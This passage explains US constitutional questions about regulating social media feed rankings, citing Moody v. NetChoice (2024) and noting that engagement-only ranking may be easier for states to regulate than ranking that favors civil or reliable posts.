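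These cases depend partly on whether a ranking is speech protected by the US Constitution. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said a platform expresses itself when it selects posts according to its own content standards. The court did not decide whether the same is true of a feed that responds only to users' behavior. States may therefore find it easier to regulate a ranking based only on engagement than one that also favors civil or reliable posts, even if the second is closer to what lawmakers want.
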